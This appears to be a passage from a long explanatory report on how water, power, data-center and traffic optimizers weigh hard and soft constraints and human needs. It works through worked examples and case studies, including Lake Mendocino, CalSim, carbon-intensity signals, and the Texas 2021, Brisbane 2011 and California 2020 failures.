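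A regulator can change even a hard constraint. In 2026 California's water board let Sonoma Water temporarily change the index used to set the Russian River's minimum flows, according to *Current Russian River and Lake Mendocino Operations* (2026). The index now depends on storage in Lake Mendocino instead of inflow to another reservoir.

### Holding water when the forecast is dry

Forecast-informed reservoir operations let Lake Mendocino stay above its winter curve when no large storm is coming. The Corps was slow to allow this. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) quotes a 2016 regulation that says operators may plan with forecasts but should base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". The lake's operators needed special permission for their first full trials, in the 2019 and 2020 water years.

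To apply the safety rule in those trials, the model simulated the lake with no releases under each inflow sequence in a 15-day forecast, and calculated the share of sequences that raised storage above 111,000 acre-feet. A "risk curve" set the largest acceptable share for each point in the 15 days. If the limit for day five was 10% and 9 of 60 sequences exceeded the threshold, the model would search for a release that reduced the number to 6. A second limit applied regardless of the forecast. In midwinter, the lake could keep at most 80,050 acre-feet, 11,650 more than the old curve allowed.

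The US Army Corps of Engineers made the scheme permanent in October 2025 with the same allowance of 11,650 acre-feet, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The safety rule seems to have become simpler, though. In the Corps' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), a notice about the draft, the extra storage depends on a single five-day forecast, and operators keep full authority. A single forecast is easier to follow but doesn't show how uncertain it is.

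Jasperse and colleagues had tested a five-day rule of this kind. In quiet weather, the rule raised the curve by 11,000 acre-feet. It returned the curve to normal if forecast inflow passed 15,000 acre-feet, and lowered it to 10,000 below normal if the forecast passed 20,000. The curve rose again only once the forecast was 3,000 below the trigger, so that small changes in a forecast near 15,000 wouldn't keep reversing the decision.

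In 2020, the third-driest year in 127, the lake ended the winter with 19% more water than it would have had under the old rules, a gain of more than 11,000 acre-feet. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a page by the Scripps research center that co-leads the project, puts the total gain between 2017 and March 2026 at about 54,500 acre-feet. In April 2026 an engineer told The Ukiah Daily Journal (*Less rain, more storage*, 2026) that the lake held 84,000 acre-feet and would otherwise have held less than 68,000. These estimates come from people who run the program, but the comparison is fairly straightforward because the old manual specified when operators had to release water.

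A fuller lake could also leave less room for floodwater. After the 2011 Brisbane flood, engineers faced accusations that they had held water too long. For Lake Mendocino, Jasperse and colleagues simulated the weather of 1985 to 2017, plus several larger invented floods, and scored each plan on 16 measures. Expected flood damage along the whole river stayed within 1% of its old level or fell slightly, but it rose by up to 2% between the towns of Hopland and Cloverdale and by up to 4% on a stretch that includes Dry Creek. The preferred plan's estimated benefits of $9.4 million a year might well cover these small increases, but the people who gain drinking water are not necessarily the ones whose buildings flood.

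### Ranked weights in CalSim

CalSim is the planning model for California's two largest water systems, the State Water Project and the federal Central Valley Project. Planners use it to estimate how a new rule or a bigger pumping plant would have performed in past weather, not to operate gates. *CalSim* (Draper, Munévar and colleagues, 2004) describes a version with 24 reservoirs and more than 900 links between points on the network, which simulates 73 years in monthly steps.

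Each month, a solver maximizes a weighted sum of flows and storage:

maximize Σ w(i) · x(i)

Here x(i) is the water in one use or one part of a reservoir, and w(i) is its weight. The largest weights go to dead storage, the water at the bottom of each reservoir. Environmental flows outrank deliveries. Among deliveries, holders of senior rights (generally the oldest legal claims) outrank customers with contracts with the two projects. Water in the flood space has a large negative weight, so the solver puts water there only when the alternatives are worse.

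Many of these priorities are therefore soft, although a limit written without a penalty is hard, meaning the software cannot break it. Central Valley Modeling's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the newer CalSim 3, explains that links for minimum river flows carry weights. Rules protecting the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, where the two projects pump much of their water south, have weights of around 5,000, among the highest in the model. The modelers set these weights using expert opinion, engineering judgment and trial and error.

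The ranking that Draper and colleagues give follows legal class and location, with no separate rank for drinking water. The model treats a city's contract as the most it can receive, and a separate rule sets the actual amount. Modelers can adjust that rule by hand to maintain minimum deliveries. CalSim 3 also leaves out emergency petitions like the one on the Russian River, so in a simulated drought it keeps enforcing rules that the state might relax and may wrongly predict who would run short of water.

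Turning a legal ranking into numbers is difficult. *Unit Penalty Setting for Linear Programming Based Priority Simulation Models* calls it a matter of "some art and controversy", partly because of return flows, the water that drains back to the river after use. Suppose a senior user has a weight of 10 and two junior users have weights of 6 each. A unit of water scores 10 if it goes to the senior user. If it goes to the upstream junior user and 80% drains back to the downstream one, it scores 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8. The solver therefore supplies both junior users first, even though the senior user has the highest weight. The paper presents an automated method for choosing weights that preserve the ranking, and applies it to CalSim. Another program, WEAP, avoids the problem by solving for priority-1 users first, as SEI's *Objective Function and Iterations* explains.

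A solver that optimizes one month at a time also gives little weight to saving water for next year. Draper and colleagues call this "too myopic", so CalSim has separate rules for how much water to deliver over the year and how much to carry over. The rules base these amounts on current storage and runoff forecasts, and the model updates them monthly until May 1.

CalSim has included some machine learning for two decades. Salt water moves into the Delta when river flow is low, and running a full physical model of salinity inside every calculation would take too long. Instead, a neural network trained on such a model estimates the salinity, and the solver uses that estimate to limit pumping. If the estimate were too low, the solver could schedule too much pumping while its results still showed that the salinity standard had been met.

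### A village and an irrigation district

Suppose a reservoir can release 100,000 cubic meters in a dry month. An irrigation district wants 150,000. A village of 1,000 people wants 6,000, or 200 liters per person per day. The planner weights each use by what a cubic meter is worth in money: $0.40 in crops, and the $0.30 that villagers pay on their water bills. With F for the district's water and V for the village's, the problem is:

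maximize 0.40 · F + 0.30 · V

subject to F + V ≤ 100,000 and V ≤ 6,000

Every cubic meter of water scores higher when it goes to crops, so the software gives the village none. A hard constraint, V ≥ 1,500, would require it to give the village at least 50 liters per person per day.

| Rule | Village | District | Value of crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village weight $0.30 | 0 m³ | 100,000 m³ | $40,000 |
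| Village weight $0.30, minimum of 1,500 m³ | 1,500 m³ | 98,500 m³ | $39,400 |
| Village weight $0.50, no minimum | 6,000 m³ | 94,000 m³ | $37,600 |

The minimum takes 1.5% of the district's water and costs the district $600 in crops, or 60 cents per villager. Raising the village's weight is a less precise fix, because the village gets nothing if its weight is below $0.40 and all it asked for if the weight is higher. No weight reliably produces the modest amount in the middle row. A soft minimum with a penalty of $0.20 for each missing cubic meter would also produce that amount, but only until the crop value rose above $0.50.

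If the district holds the senior right, an engineer can't set the village's minimum alone. Someone with legal authority has to decide whether the village comes first and, if so, whether it owes the district $600.

### Searching for compromises

Multi-objective search puts off the choice of weights. The software starts with many candidate operating rules and simulates each over years of inflow, keeping a separate score for each objective. It discards any rule if another scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Then it varies the remaining rules and repeats. The rules left at the end are the *Pareto set*, in which no objective can be improved without worsening another.

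In the drought example, the Pareto set contains every split that uses all the water and gives the village between 0 and 6,000 cubic meters, including the one that gives it nothing. An efficient split can still be terrible, and the search won't remove it unless someone sets a minimum allocation beforehand or rejects the split afterward.

A need must also be written as an objective or a limit to affect the result. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams on the Nile, with monthly decisions for 20 years. Its objectives are to reduce irrigation shortfalls in Egypt, reduce them in Sudan, increase hydropower in Ethiopia, and keep the water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough to generate electricity. All four are soft, meaning the search can trade each against the others. They don't include drinking water or the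 water rights that the three countries dispute.

They also compared learned controllers with an established evolutionary search, the variation-and-selection method described above. For this job, at least in 2025, machine learning gave people fewer and worse options to choose from. The best learned method found 41 compromises on average, while the evolutionary search found 327, and its score for their range and quality was 68% of the evolutionary search's.

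Planners have also used evolutionary search on the Colorado River. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes how researchers linked it to the federal river model and found a set of efficient policies for Lake Mead, scored on eight objectives for water storage and supply. The public could later use a related tool to design operating strategies online, from December 2023 to March 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). Officials made the decision, and the Interior Department (2026) issued a ten-year framework that August, with operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028.

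### Limits on learned controllers

Recent research controllers mix hard and soft limits in ways that can look arbitrary. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a dam with a minimum release of 5 cubic meters per second. The simulator enforces this minimum by raising any smaller release to 5. Flooding, a nearly empty lake and releases that break the limits only lower the controller's score, with weights that the user sets. *MARLIN* (2025), which coordinates several reservoirs with help from a language model, does almost the reverse. It sets hard limits on water levels and releases, but treats the river's ecological flow as one of four objectives, alongside flood safety, water supply and efficiency. The hard limit on water level can't always be enforced, since a big enough storm will fill a reservoir whatever the controller does.

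*Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) presents a controller for two reservoirs in a row. A logarithmic penalty grows steeply as either reservoir nears its limits, which makes a soft constraint behave almost like a hard one. Another penalty discourages one reservoir from being much fuller than the other, which the paper describes as an equitable distribution of water. This is fair between reservoirs, but it could be quite unfair to people if one reservoir supplies 1,000 of them and the other 100,000.

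For water already in the pipes, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, built a pump controller that cuts energy costs and carbon while keeping a building's tank near a safe level. They measure its safety against a trusted conventional controller:

R(learned, h) ≤ (1 + λ) · R(trusted, h), for every step h

R is the total risk up to step h, based on how far the tank is from its normal level and how hard the pumps are working. With λ at 0.2, the learned controller may build up at most 20% more risk than the trusted one. Yang and colleagues prove that averaging the two controllers' actions can't guarantee this, because a sufficiently bad action from the learned controller can break the limit even if it has little weight in the average. Their method allows only actions that preserve the guarantee. In their experiments on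 a building's water supply, it reduced energy and environmental costs and stayed within the limit.

Because R is a running total, though, a controller that keeps risk low for several hours can then take a large risk in a single hour. Suppose the trusted controller adds 1 unit of risk an hour and the learned one adds 0.5 for nine hours. By the tenth hour the limit is 12 and the learned controller has accumulated 4.5, so the inequality alone would allow it to add 7.5 units in that hour. A large tank may absorb a bad hour. The same rule would suit chlorine dosing at a treatment plant poorly, because one hour of badly treated water can make people ill even if the previous nine hours were good. A dosing controller needs a separate minimum and maximum for every hour.

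## What do emissions optimizers count, and what do they miss?

Software that cuts emissions by shifting electricity use has to estimate how much carbon dioxide power plants emit to supply a car charger or a data center, because no meter there measures it. If the estimate is poor, the software can raise emissions while its own records show a saving. Even an accurate carbon total leaves out other effects on people, such as the soot they breathe and the water that cooling towers evaporate.

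### What each tool minimizes

Google's data centers run jobs that can wait a few hours, such as processing YouTube videos, alongside services like Search that can't. Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters*, describe the software that delays the flexible jobs. Once a day, it sets hourly limits on the next day's computing by solving this problem:

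minimize α · Σ a(h) · P(h) + β · Σ y

Here a(h) is the forecast carbon intensity of the local grid in hour h, P(h) is the power a cluster of machines uses in that hour, and y is the cluster's highest power use that day. The sums run over all of Google's clusters. α is a price per kilogram of carbon dioxide, and β is a price per megawatt of peak power. Without the peak term, the software could push so much work into the cleanest hours that Google would need more machines.

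The main constraint is that each cluster must complete its flexible work within the day. Google accepts missing this target about one day a month. If demand runs close to the limit two days in a row, the software can stop shifting that cluster's work for a week. The optimizer is conventional, and the demand forecasts come from weighted averages and simple linear models.

Charging tools work similarly. Apple's *Use Clean Energy Charging on your iPhone* describes a feature that uses a forecast of carbon emissions to choose when to charge, and is on by default in the United States. The learned car-charging controller in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) uses the Irish grid's carbon intensity, updated every 15 minutes.

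*Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) models an industrial electricity user, such as a hydrogen plant, that chooses its electricity use P, within a minimum and a maximum, to maximize (r − p − c · a) · P. Here r is what a megawatt-hour is worth to the user, p is its price, c is the cost the user puts on a ton of carbon dioxide, and a is the grid's carbon intensity.

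Traffic software can cut emissions without changing the power grid. Google Research's *Green Light* recommends new timings for traffic lights. One of its methods gives two neighboring intersections the same cycle length, then searches for the delay between their green lights that minimizes vehicles' emissions and travel times.

### Average and marginal emissions

The *average* carbon intensity of a grid is its total emissions in an hour divided by the electricity it supplied in that hour. Google's scheduler uses this figure. The *marginal* intensity is the change in emissions when demand changes slightly, which depends only on the plants that adjust their output in response.

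Suppose a data center moves 10 MWh of work from six in the evening to two in the morning. If the plants that turn down in the evening emit 500 kg per MWh and the plants that turn up at night emit 900, emissions rise by 10 × (900 − 500) = 4,000 kg. If the grid's average is 400 kg per MWh in the evening and 200 at night, a calculation based on averages instead shows a saving of 10 × (400 − 200) = 2,000 kg. The night average is lower because of wind farms and nuclear plants that would have run anyway.

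Conflicts like this are common. Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, compared average and marginal intensity in 65 regions for 2022 and found a negative correlation in 36 of them. They then scheduled one-hour jobs that could wait up to a day. Choosing hours by average intensity cut average-based emissions by 18%, and choosing by marginal intensity cut marginal-based emissions by 11%, but each method raised emissions by the other's measure. Moving jobs between regions was safer, since each method still produced some savings by the other's measure. The marginal figures are estimates from the data company WattTime, so these results show how much the two measures disagree, not the true change in emissions.

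Relying on average emissions can also concentrate demand cuts on the grid where they save less carbon. In a small example by Jiang and colleagues, customers put a cost of $20 on each ton of carbon dioxide. On a grid with high average emissions but fairly clean marginal plants, they cut their demand by a third, saving about half a ton per megawatt-hour. On a grid with low average emissions and a dirty marginal plant, they cut demand by less than 3%, even though each megawatt-hour cut would have saved a full ton.

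Marginal figures can also be inaccurate when the change in demand is large. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, simulated every hour of 2025 on the fossil-fuel plants of PJM, the largest US grid operator. In one January hour, the next plant available to meet extra demand was a coal unit emitting 0.96 tons per MWh. It had only 47.5 MW to spare, so a data center adding 100 MW would have drawn the rest from a gas plant emitting 0.40 tons per MWh. The true rate for the added 100 MW was 0.66 tons per MWh, which the marginal figure overstated by 45%. For an increase of 1,000 MW, the marginal figure was off by more than 10% in 60% to 83% of hours in every month except July. For 50 MW, it was off by that much in only 7% to 12% of hours.

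The average did worse, underestimating the emissions caused by a data center's added demand by 47% to 59%, depending on the month. The real gap is probably smaller, because the simulation leaves out transmission limits and has coal plants responding about twice as often as PJM's own data show. Shi and Yan want grid operators to publish separate figures for demand increases and decreases of several standard sizes.

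Errors in single hours partly cancel over longer periods. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) simulated data centers that moved work according to marginal rates, and the grid's emissions changed by close to 90% of the predicted amount. According to *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026), average figures can still help with small shifts but don't predict how a grid responds to large ones. For car charging, *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging* (2025) uses marginal rates and cites earlier work in which average figures led to higher emissions.

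### The case for average figures

In *Marginal vs average*, an article for the data company Electricity Maps, Corradi imagines a grid with one solar farm and one gas plant. The gas plant always responds to extra demand, so the marginal emissions figure is the same all day and gives an electric-car driver no reason to charge at noon. The average figure favors noon because solar power lowers it then. If thousands of drivers charge at noon for ten years, investors have a reason to build more solar farms, and the marginal figure misses that benefit.

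He also argues that nobody can check a marginal figure. To identify the plant that responded to one car, an engineer would have to compare the grid with an identical grid on which the driver never plugged in. Electricity Maps stopped offering marginal data in 2024, partly for this reason, according to its *From power markets to reality*. The company has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells average data and supplied the forecasts for Google's scheduler. But WattTime, which sells marginal data, also concedes that nobody can measure marginal emissions directly.

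The argument about new solar farms is a good objection to short-run marginal rates, but it doesn't show that the average rate is right. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, tested a long-run marginal rate, which includes how lasting demand affects what companies build. This rate estimated the effect on emissions better than the average or short-run marginal rate did, but most regions don't have one yet.

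In *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, Wiesner and Kao (2025) prefer that software follow excess power, the electricity that a grid would otherwise waste. From this figure, unlike from a marginal rate, a data center can tell how much more power it can use before another plant has to start. California's grid operator already publishes hourly data on wasted power. But in an hour with no excess, the figure is zero whether the next plant burns gas or coal, so the software can't use it to choose between them.

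Average rates are better suited to accounting, because they divide all of a grid's emissions among its customers without counting any twice. Location-based reports under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies follow, use average rates, and a revision due in 2028 will keep that method. A company that schedules by marginal rates could therefore cut its real emissions but have to report an increase. Shi and Yan recommend reporting both the average and marginal figures.

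### Local air pollution

A ton of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The harm from soot and sulfur dioxide depends on the wind and on how many people live downwind. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, therefore added a health price to the formula that assigns work to data centers:

minimize Σ (e(i) + k(i) + c · r(i)) · w(i)

For data center i, w(i) is the energy its work requires, e(i) is the electricity price, k(i) is the estimated health cost per kilowatt-hour, r(i) is the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour, and c is the carbon price. The simulation applied the formula to one technology company's 13 US locations and allowed each site to use up to 1.5 times its actual energy use. The table shows the change from the company's actual pattern of use in 2023.

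| What the software minimizes | Carbon | Health cost | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | −7.2% | +2.8% | +1.2% |
| Health cost only | −0.9% | −26.3% | −2.0% |
| Electricity cost, and carbon at $200 a ton | −6.0% | −2.5% | −2.9% |
| The same, plus health cost | −3.7% | −22.2% | −3.2% |

Minimizing carbon alone made the estimated health damage worse, because the company's lower-carbon sites tended to have higher health costs. In the last two rows, adding the health price gives up about 160,000 tons of carbon savings and avoids about $77 million in health costs, or roughly $480 for each ton given up. That seems a good trade at a carbon price of $200 a ton. But the health prices are rough, because they count only deaths and depend on a simplified model of how pollution travels.

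A price on health damage also lowers total damage without protecting any particular place. Han and colleagues estimate that in the worst-affected county, the health cost of US data centers per household is about seven times the national average. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centers in neighboring Virginia. Residents who object to a data center near their homes may live far from the people who breathe most of its pollution.

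Backup generators can also make the carbon record misleading. When a data center switches to its own diesel generators, demand on the grid falls, and software that counts only grid emissions would record a saving. US rules allow these generators to run for up to 50 hours a year for some non-emergency purposes, including relieving the grid. Han and colleagues estimate that Virginia's generators contribute to 13 to 19 deaths a year across the country if they emit 10% of what their permits allow. These switches can involve a lot of power. Shi and Yan recount that in July 2026, a transmission fault in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of data-center demand to on-site backup supplies.

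### Water for cooling

Many data centers use cooling towers, which save electricity by evaporating water. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, put typical use at 1 to 4 liters per kilowatt-hour the servers consume, and up to 9 liters in an Arizona summer. At the Arizona rate, servers drawing 1 MW evaporate 9,000 liters an hour. Most of this water is drinking-grade, as was nearly 90% of the supply for Google's US data centers in 2021.

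When a data center saves electricity by using a cooling tower, it also saves some water at power plants, but often much less than the tower evaporates. Suppose the tower evaporates 4 liters to save 0.2 kilowatt-hours, and the power plant uses 2 liters per kilowatt-hour. The data center saves 0.4 liters at the plant and uses ten times as much from the local supply. An optimizer that minimizes only energy or carbon, including a learned cooling controller, would still choose the tower in a drought.

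Software that moves work between regions can concentrate the problem. Load balancing that seeks cheap or renewable power may send more work to water-inefficient sites, as *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* (2024) warns. Li and colleagues tested a remedy. To the usual energy cost, they add a penalty on the highest carbon footprint in any region and another on the highest water footprint:

minimize energy cost + μ · max(carbon in region i) + ν · max(water in region i)

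The simulation covered ten data centers answering requests to a language model for 18 days. The energy cost in the table is the average per data center.

| Rule for assigning work | Energy cost | Most water in any region | Most carbon in any region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest data center | $47,038 | 2,091 m³ | 143 tons |
| Lowest energy cost | $29,170 | 2,608 m³ | 205 tons |
| Lowest total carbon | $47,708 | 2,672 m³ | 167 tons |
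| Penalty on the worst-affected region | $37,643 | 1,928 m³ | 139 tons |

Minimizing total carbon cut carbon by 19% and total water use by 3% compared with sending each request to the nearest site, but water use in the region that used the most rose by 28%. Penalizing the impact on the worst-affected region avoided this increase, but cost 29% more than the cheapest rule.

The penalty is a soft constraint, so it doesn't cap any region's water use. Its effect also depends on how engineers define the "worst" region. Li and colleagues' formula can give more weight to places short of water, but their experiments counted every liter equally. A rainy region could therefore count as the worst, while a dry region that used slightly less water got no protection.

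They also treated carbon as a good indicator of local air pollution. Three of them later worked on the health study, which found only a weak-to-moderate correlation between carbon and health costs across US grid regions, and a negative correlation across the company's sites. Limiting regional carbon is therefore a poor substitute for limiting soot.

### Traffic lights

Google's Green Light estimates an intersection's current signal timing, models the traffic with driving data from Google Maps, and recommends changes that city engineers can accept or reject. Google Research reports a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower greenhouse gas emissions. These figures come from early data averaged over coordinated intersections, and the emissions model treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. By May 2025 the project covered 114 intersections in Boston and was live in 18 cities, according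 to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025).

The objective that Google Research describes covers vehicles' emissions and travel times, but not pedestrians. The results it gives to cities cover stops, traffic flow and emissions. Engineers apply the changes under their city's existing policies, which may protect crossing times. The published figures don't show how long pedestrians waited before and after the changes, so harm to them is a plausible risk that these figures can't confirm or rule out.

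The risk comes partly from making intersections share a cycle length. Suppose one intersection has an 80-second cycle and its neighbor has a 120-second cycle. To coordinate them, the software sets both to 120 seconds. If the walk signal lasts 10 seconds in each cycle of C seconds and pedestrians arrive at random, their average wait is (C − 10)² / (2C) seconds. At the first intersection, their average wait rises from about 31 seconds to 50, while recorded emissions fall.

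Total vehicle delay includes drivers on side streets, but there are few of them. If a longer green light on the main road saves 600 drivers 3 seconds each and delays 60 side-street drivers by 15 seconds each, the total falls by 900 seconds. Similarly, a navigation app that minimizes each driver's fuel use might send cars past a school to avoid a hill.

City engineers are well placed to catch these effects if they measure them. The results of a timing change are hard to predict even for vehicles. Google's researchers studied changes to cycle lengths in ten cities and found that many of the changes increased delay. A hard limit on waiting would protect pedestrians more reliably than counting on an engineer to remember them. If the walk signal lasts 10 seconds, limiting the longest wait to 80 seconds rules out any cycle over 90 seconds. The two intersections would then have to share a shorter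 cycle, which would probably make drivers stop more often.

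## What has gone wrong when a human need was missing or ranked too low?

Blackouts and floods lead to inquiries far more often than longer waits at a crosswalk do. Investigators, courts and grid operators have described in detail what happened in Texas, Brisbane, California and northern Virginia, and news reports cover a smaller case in Colorado. In these cases, people and software mostly followed their instructions, but the instructions left something out or relied on bad information. The decisions came from human operators, fixed rules and conventional optimization, not machine learning.

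### Texas, February 2021

Power plants across Texas began to fail in extreme cold on the night of February 14, 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, the joint federal inquiry from NERC (the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids), reconstructs the next few hours. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW of demand, then another 1,000 MW. Plants kept failing, and the grid's frequency, which drops when demand exceeds supply, kept falling. If the frequency had stayed below the danger level for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW more generation would have disconnected automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Operators brought it back above that level after a little more than four minutes.

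The cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. Utilities made them by switching off feeders that weren't on their critical-load lists. Many of the wells and processing plants that supply gas to power stations run on grid electricity. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation of the inquiry's preliminary findings, most of the gas sites surveyed were not on the lists or protected in any other way. Utilities therefore cut power to some of the sites fueling the remaining power plants.

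A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose the grid is short by D megawatts, and each megawatt that utilities cut also stops the fuel for f megawatts of generation. To close the gap, they have to cut

D / (1 − f)

If the shortage is 1,000 MW and f is 0.2, operators have to cut 1,250 MW. If f is 0.5, they have to cut 2,000 MW, and if f is 1 or more, no amount of cutting will end the shortage. Putting every gas site on the protected list brings f down to zero.

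Nobody knows the real value of f in Texas. Gas production started to fall around February 7, a week before the first ordered power cuts, because wells froze or lost power, or their owners shut them to prevent damage. The storm also knocked out power lines to gas sites during the same days as the ordered cuts, so FERC calls the exact effect of load shedding unknown. In Texas and the neighboring grids that the storm hit, freezing caused 44.2% of the generator failures and reductions, and gas supply problems caused 27.3%. Load shedding accounts for an unknown part of that 27.3%, because it worsened a fuel shortage that had already begun.

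More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, and NERC connects most of the deaths to the outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and illnesses that the cold made worse. A mother and her seven-year-old daughter died of carbon monoxide poisoning, and a 60-year-old disabled man died of hypothermia. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. Broken pipes and low water pressure left more than 14 million people under orders to boil their water. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion.

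The outages were spread very unevenly. Demand had reached a winter record of about 70,000 MW the evening before the cuts began. If utilities had spread a 20,000 MW cut evenly over that demand, each customer would have been without power for about seven hours a day. Instead, some people had no power for four days while others never lost it, depending largely on whether their home shared a feeder with a hospital or another protected site.

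The inquiry recommended mandatory standards to protect critical gas sites from both manual and automatic load shedding. It also wanted grid operators to stop using those sites for demand response, in which customers agree to cut their use when power is short. Finally, it recommended that operators keep the feeders they cut manually separate from those that disconnect automatically when frequency falls, and manually cut the automatic ones only as a last resort.

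Engineers already knew that the gas supply depended on electricity. After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators devoted a section of their report to the problem, noting that gas compressors increasingly ran on electricity. Ten years later, most of these sites still turned out to be unprotected. ERCOT's operators ordered the cuts and utilities chose the feeders from their lists, so machine learning had no role in the choice.

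### Brisbane, January 2011

A class action accused Brisbane's flood engineers of holding water for too long. *Rodriguez judgment summary* (2019) describes how four engineers ran flood operations at the Wivenhoe and Somerset dams from January 2 to 11, 2011, and were effectively bound by a flood manual. According to *Court finds dam operators liable for causing the Brisbane floods*, by the law firm Barry Nilsson, the manual put protecting the dams and avoiding urban flooding ahead of keeping rural bridges above water. It also required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy.

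These priorities conflict because releasing water early covers the low bridges and cuts off rural communities, while holding it back leaves less room for the next storm. In an invented example, a dam has space for 300 million cubic meters of floodwater, and the forecast is for 500 million over three days. Releases above 30 million a day cover the bridges, and releases above 80 million flood homes. The table compares engineers who wait for the lake to rise with engineers who act on the forecast. All figures are in millions of cubic meters.

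| Day | Inflow | Release if they wait | Space left | Release if they act on the forecast | Space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 230 | 80 | 280 |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 110 | 80 | 210 |
| 3 | 250 | 140 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Both groups rank homes above bridges, but the engineers who wait flood homes on the third day. Those who act on the forecast will have flooded the bridges unnecessarily if the storm misses the dam. A ranking of objectives is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether to use the current or the forecast water level.

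This was a central dispute in the real case, *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Auth* (2019). The headnotes list the questions of whether the manual required actual or predicted reservoir levels and whether the engineers could release water once a dam was below its full supply level, the normal limit for stored drinking water. The lead plaintiff owned a sporting goods store in the suburb of Fairfield, which flooded on January 12, a day after the engineers ordered further releases from Wivenhoe.

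In November 2019 a New South Wales judge found that the engineers had been negligent. He held three defendants liable for the losses: Seqwater, which owned the dams; SunWater, its contractor; and the State of Queensland. According to an account of the appeal by the law firm Maurice Blackburn, SunWater and the State later settled, leaving Seqwater as the only appellant. Shortly before the hearing, Seqwater dropped its argument that it had owed no duty of care.

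Three appeal judges set the 2019 decision aside in September 2021. *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* explains their 324-page ruling for water engineers. According to Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, one issue was whether a lower standard of care for public authorities protected Seqwater.

The 2019 finding therefore doesn't prove that the engineers were negligent. But the appeal concerned legal fault, a narrower question than whether earlier releases would have kept more buildings dry. The manual ranked homes above bridges, so if the trial judge's criticism was sound, the fault lay in how the engineers used the forecasts. People made these decisions using the manual and rainfall forecasts, and the dispute did not concern machine learning. Seqwater had reissued the manual by November 2019.

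### California, August 2020

CAISO cut power to customers in rotation on August 14 and 15, 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States. The governor asked for an explanation, and in January 2021 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2021) announced the final analysis with CAISO and the state's energy commission.

Market software was part of the reason for California's mid-August 2020 outages. A day ahead, utilities and other buyers submit the amount of electricity they plan to use, and an optimizer matches it to supply. CAISO then runs a second optimization, called residual unit commitment, to make sure enough power plants will be available for the demand CAISO itself forecasts. Troutman Energy Report's *CAISO, CEC, and CPUC Conclude Several Factors Caused Mid-August Outages in California* (2020) summarizes the preliminary findings that buyers had scheduled too little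 demand and that an earlier "enhancement" to the second optimization had inadvertently stopped it from detecting this. Convergence bids, which are bets on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices with no power behind them, also hid how tight supply was.

Suppose, using invented figures, that CAISO forecasts demand of 47,000 MW for tomorrow evening, plants can supply 46,000 MW, and buyers schedule only 44,000 MW. The market appears to have 2,000 MW to spare and sells it to neighboring states. When demand reaches 47,000 MW the next evening, California is 3,000 MW short. If the second optimization had worked, CAISO could have stopped the exports and been only 1,000 MW short, so a third as many customers would have lost power.

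The software can't be blamed for the whole shortage in this example, since some of it would have remained anyway. The official list of causes also includes the heat, which disabled 1,400 to 2,000 MW of gas-fired generation, and planning targets that had not kept up with demand in the early evening. According to CAISO's *Report on System Market Issues August and September* (2020), written by its market monitoring department, the state required enough capacity for the peak expected in an average year plus 15%. The state's rules for counting capacity also overestimated what many plants could deliver in the early evening, when solar output is low and demand is still high.

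CAISO suspended convergence bidding from August 18 to 21. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020) also describes an emergency rule change effective September 5, three weeks after the blackouts. The market software solves each problem twice, in a "scheduling run" that settles who gets power and a "pricing run" that calculates prices. CAISO switched the day-ahead commitment process from using the pricing run's schedules to using the scheduling run's. It also made the exports approved in that process the reference for exports in the real-time market.

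All of this was conventional optimization. A faster or learned optimizer wouldn't have helped, because any program that relied on the buyers' figure of 44,000 MW would have found the same surplus to sell.

### Colorado, August 2022

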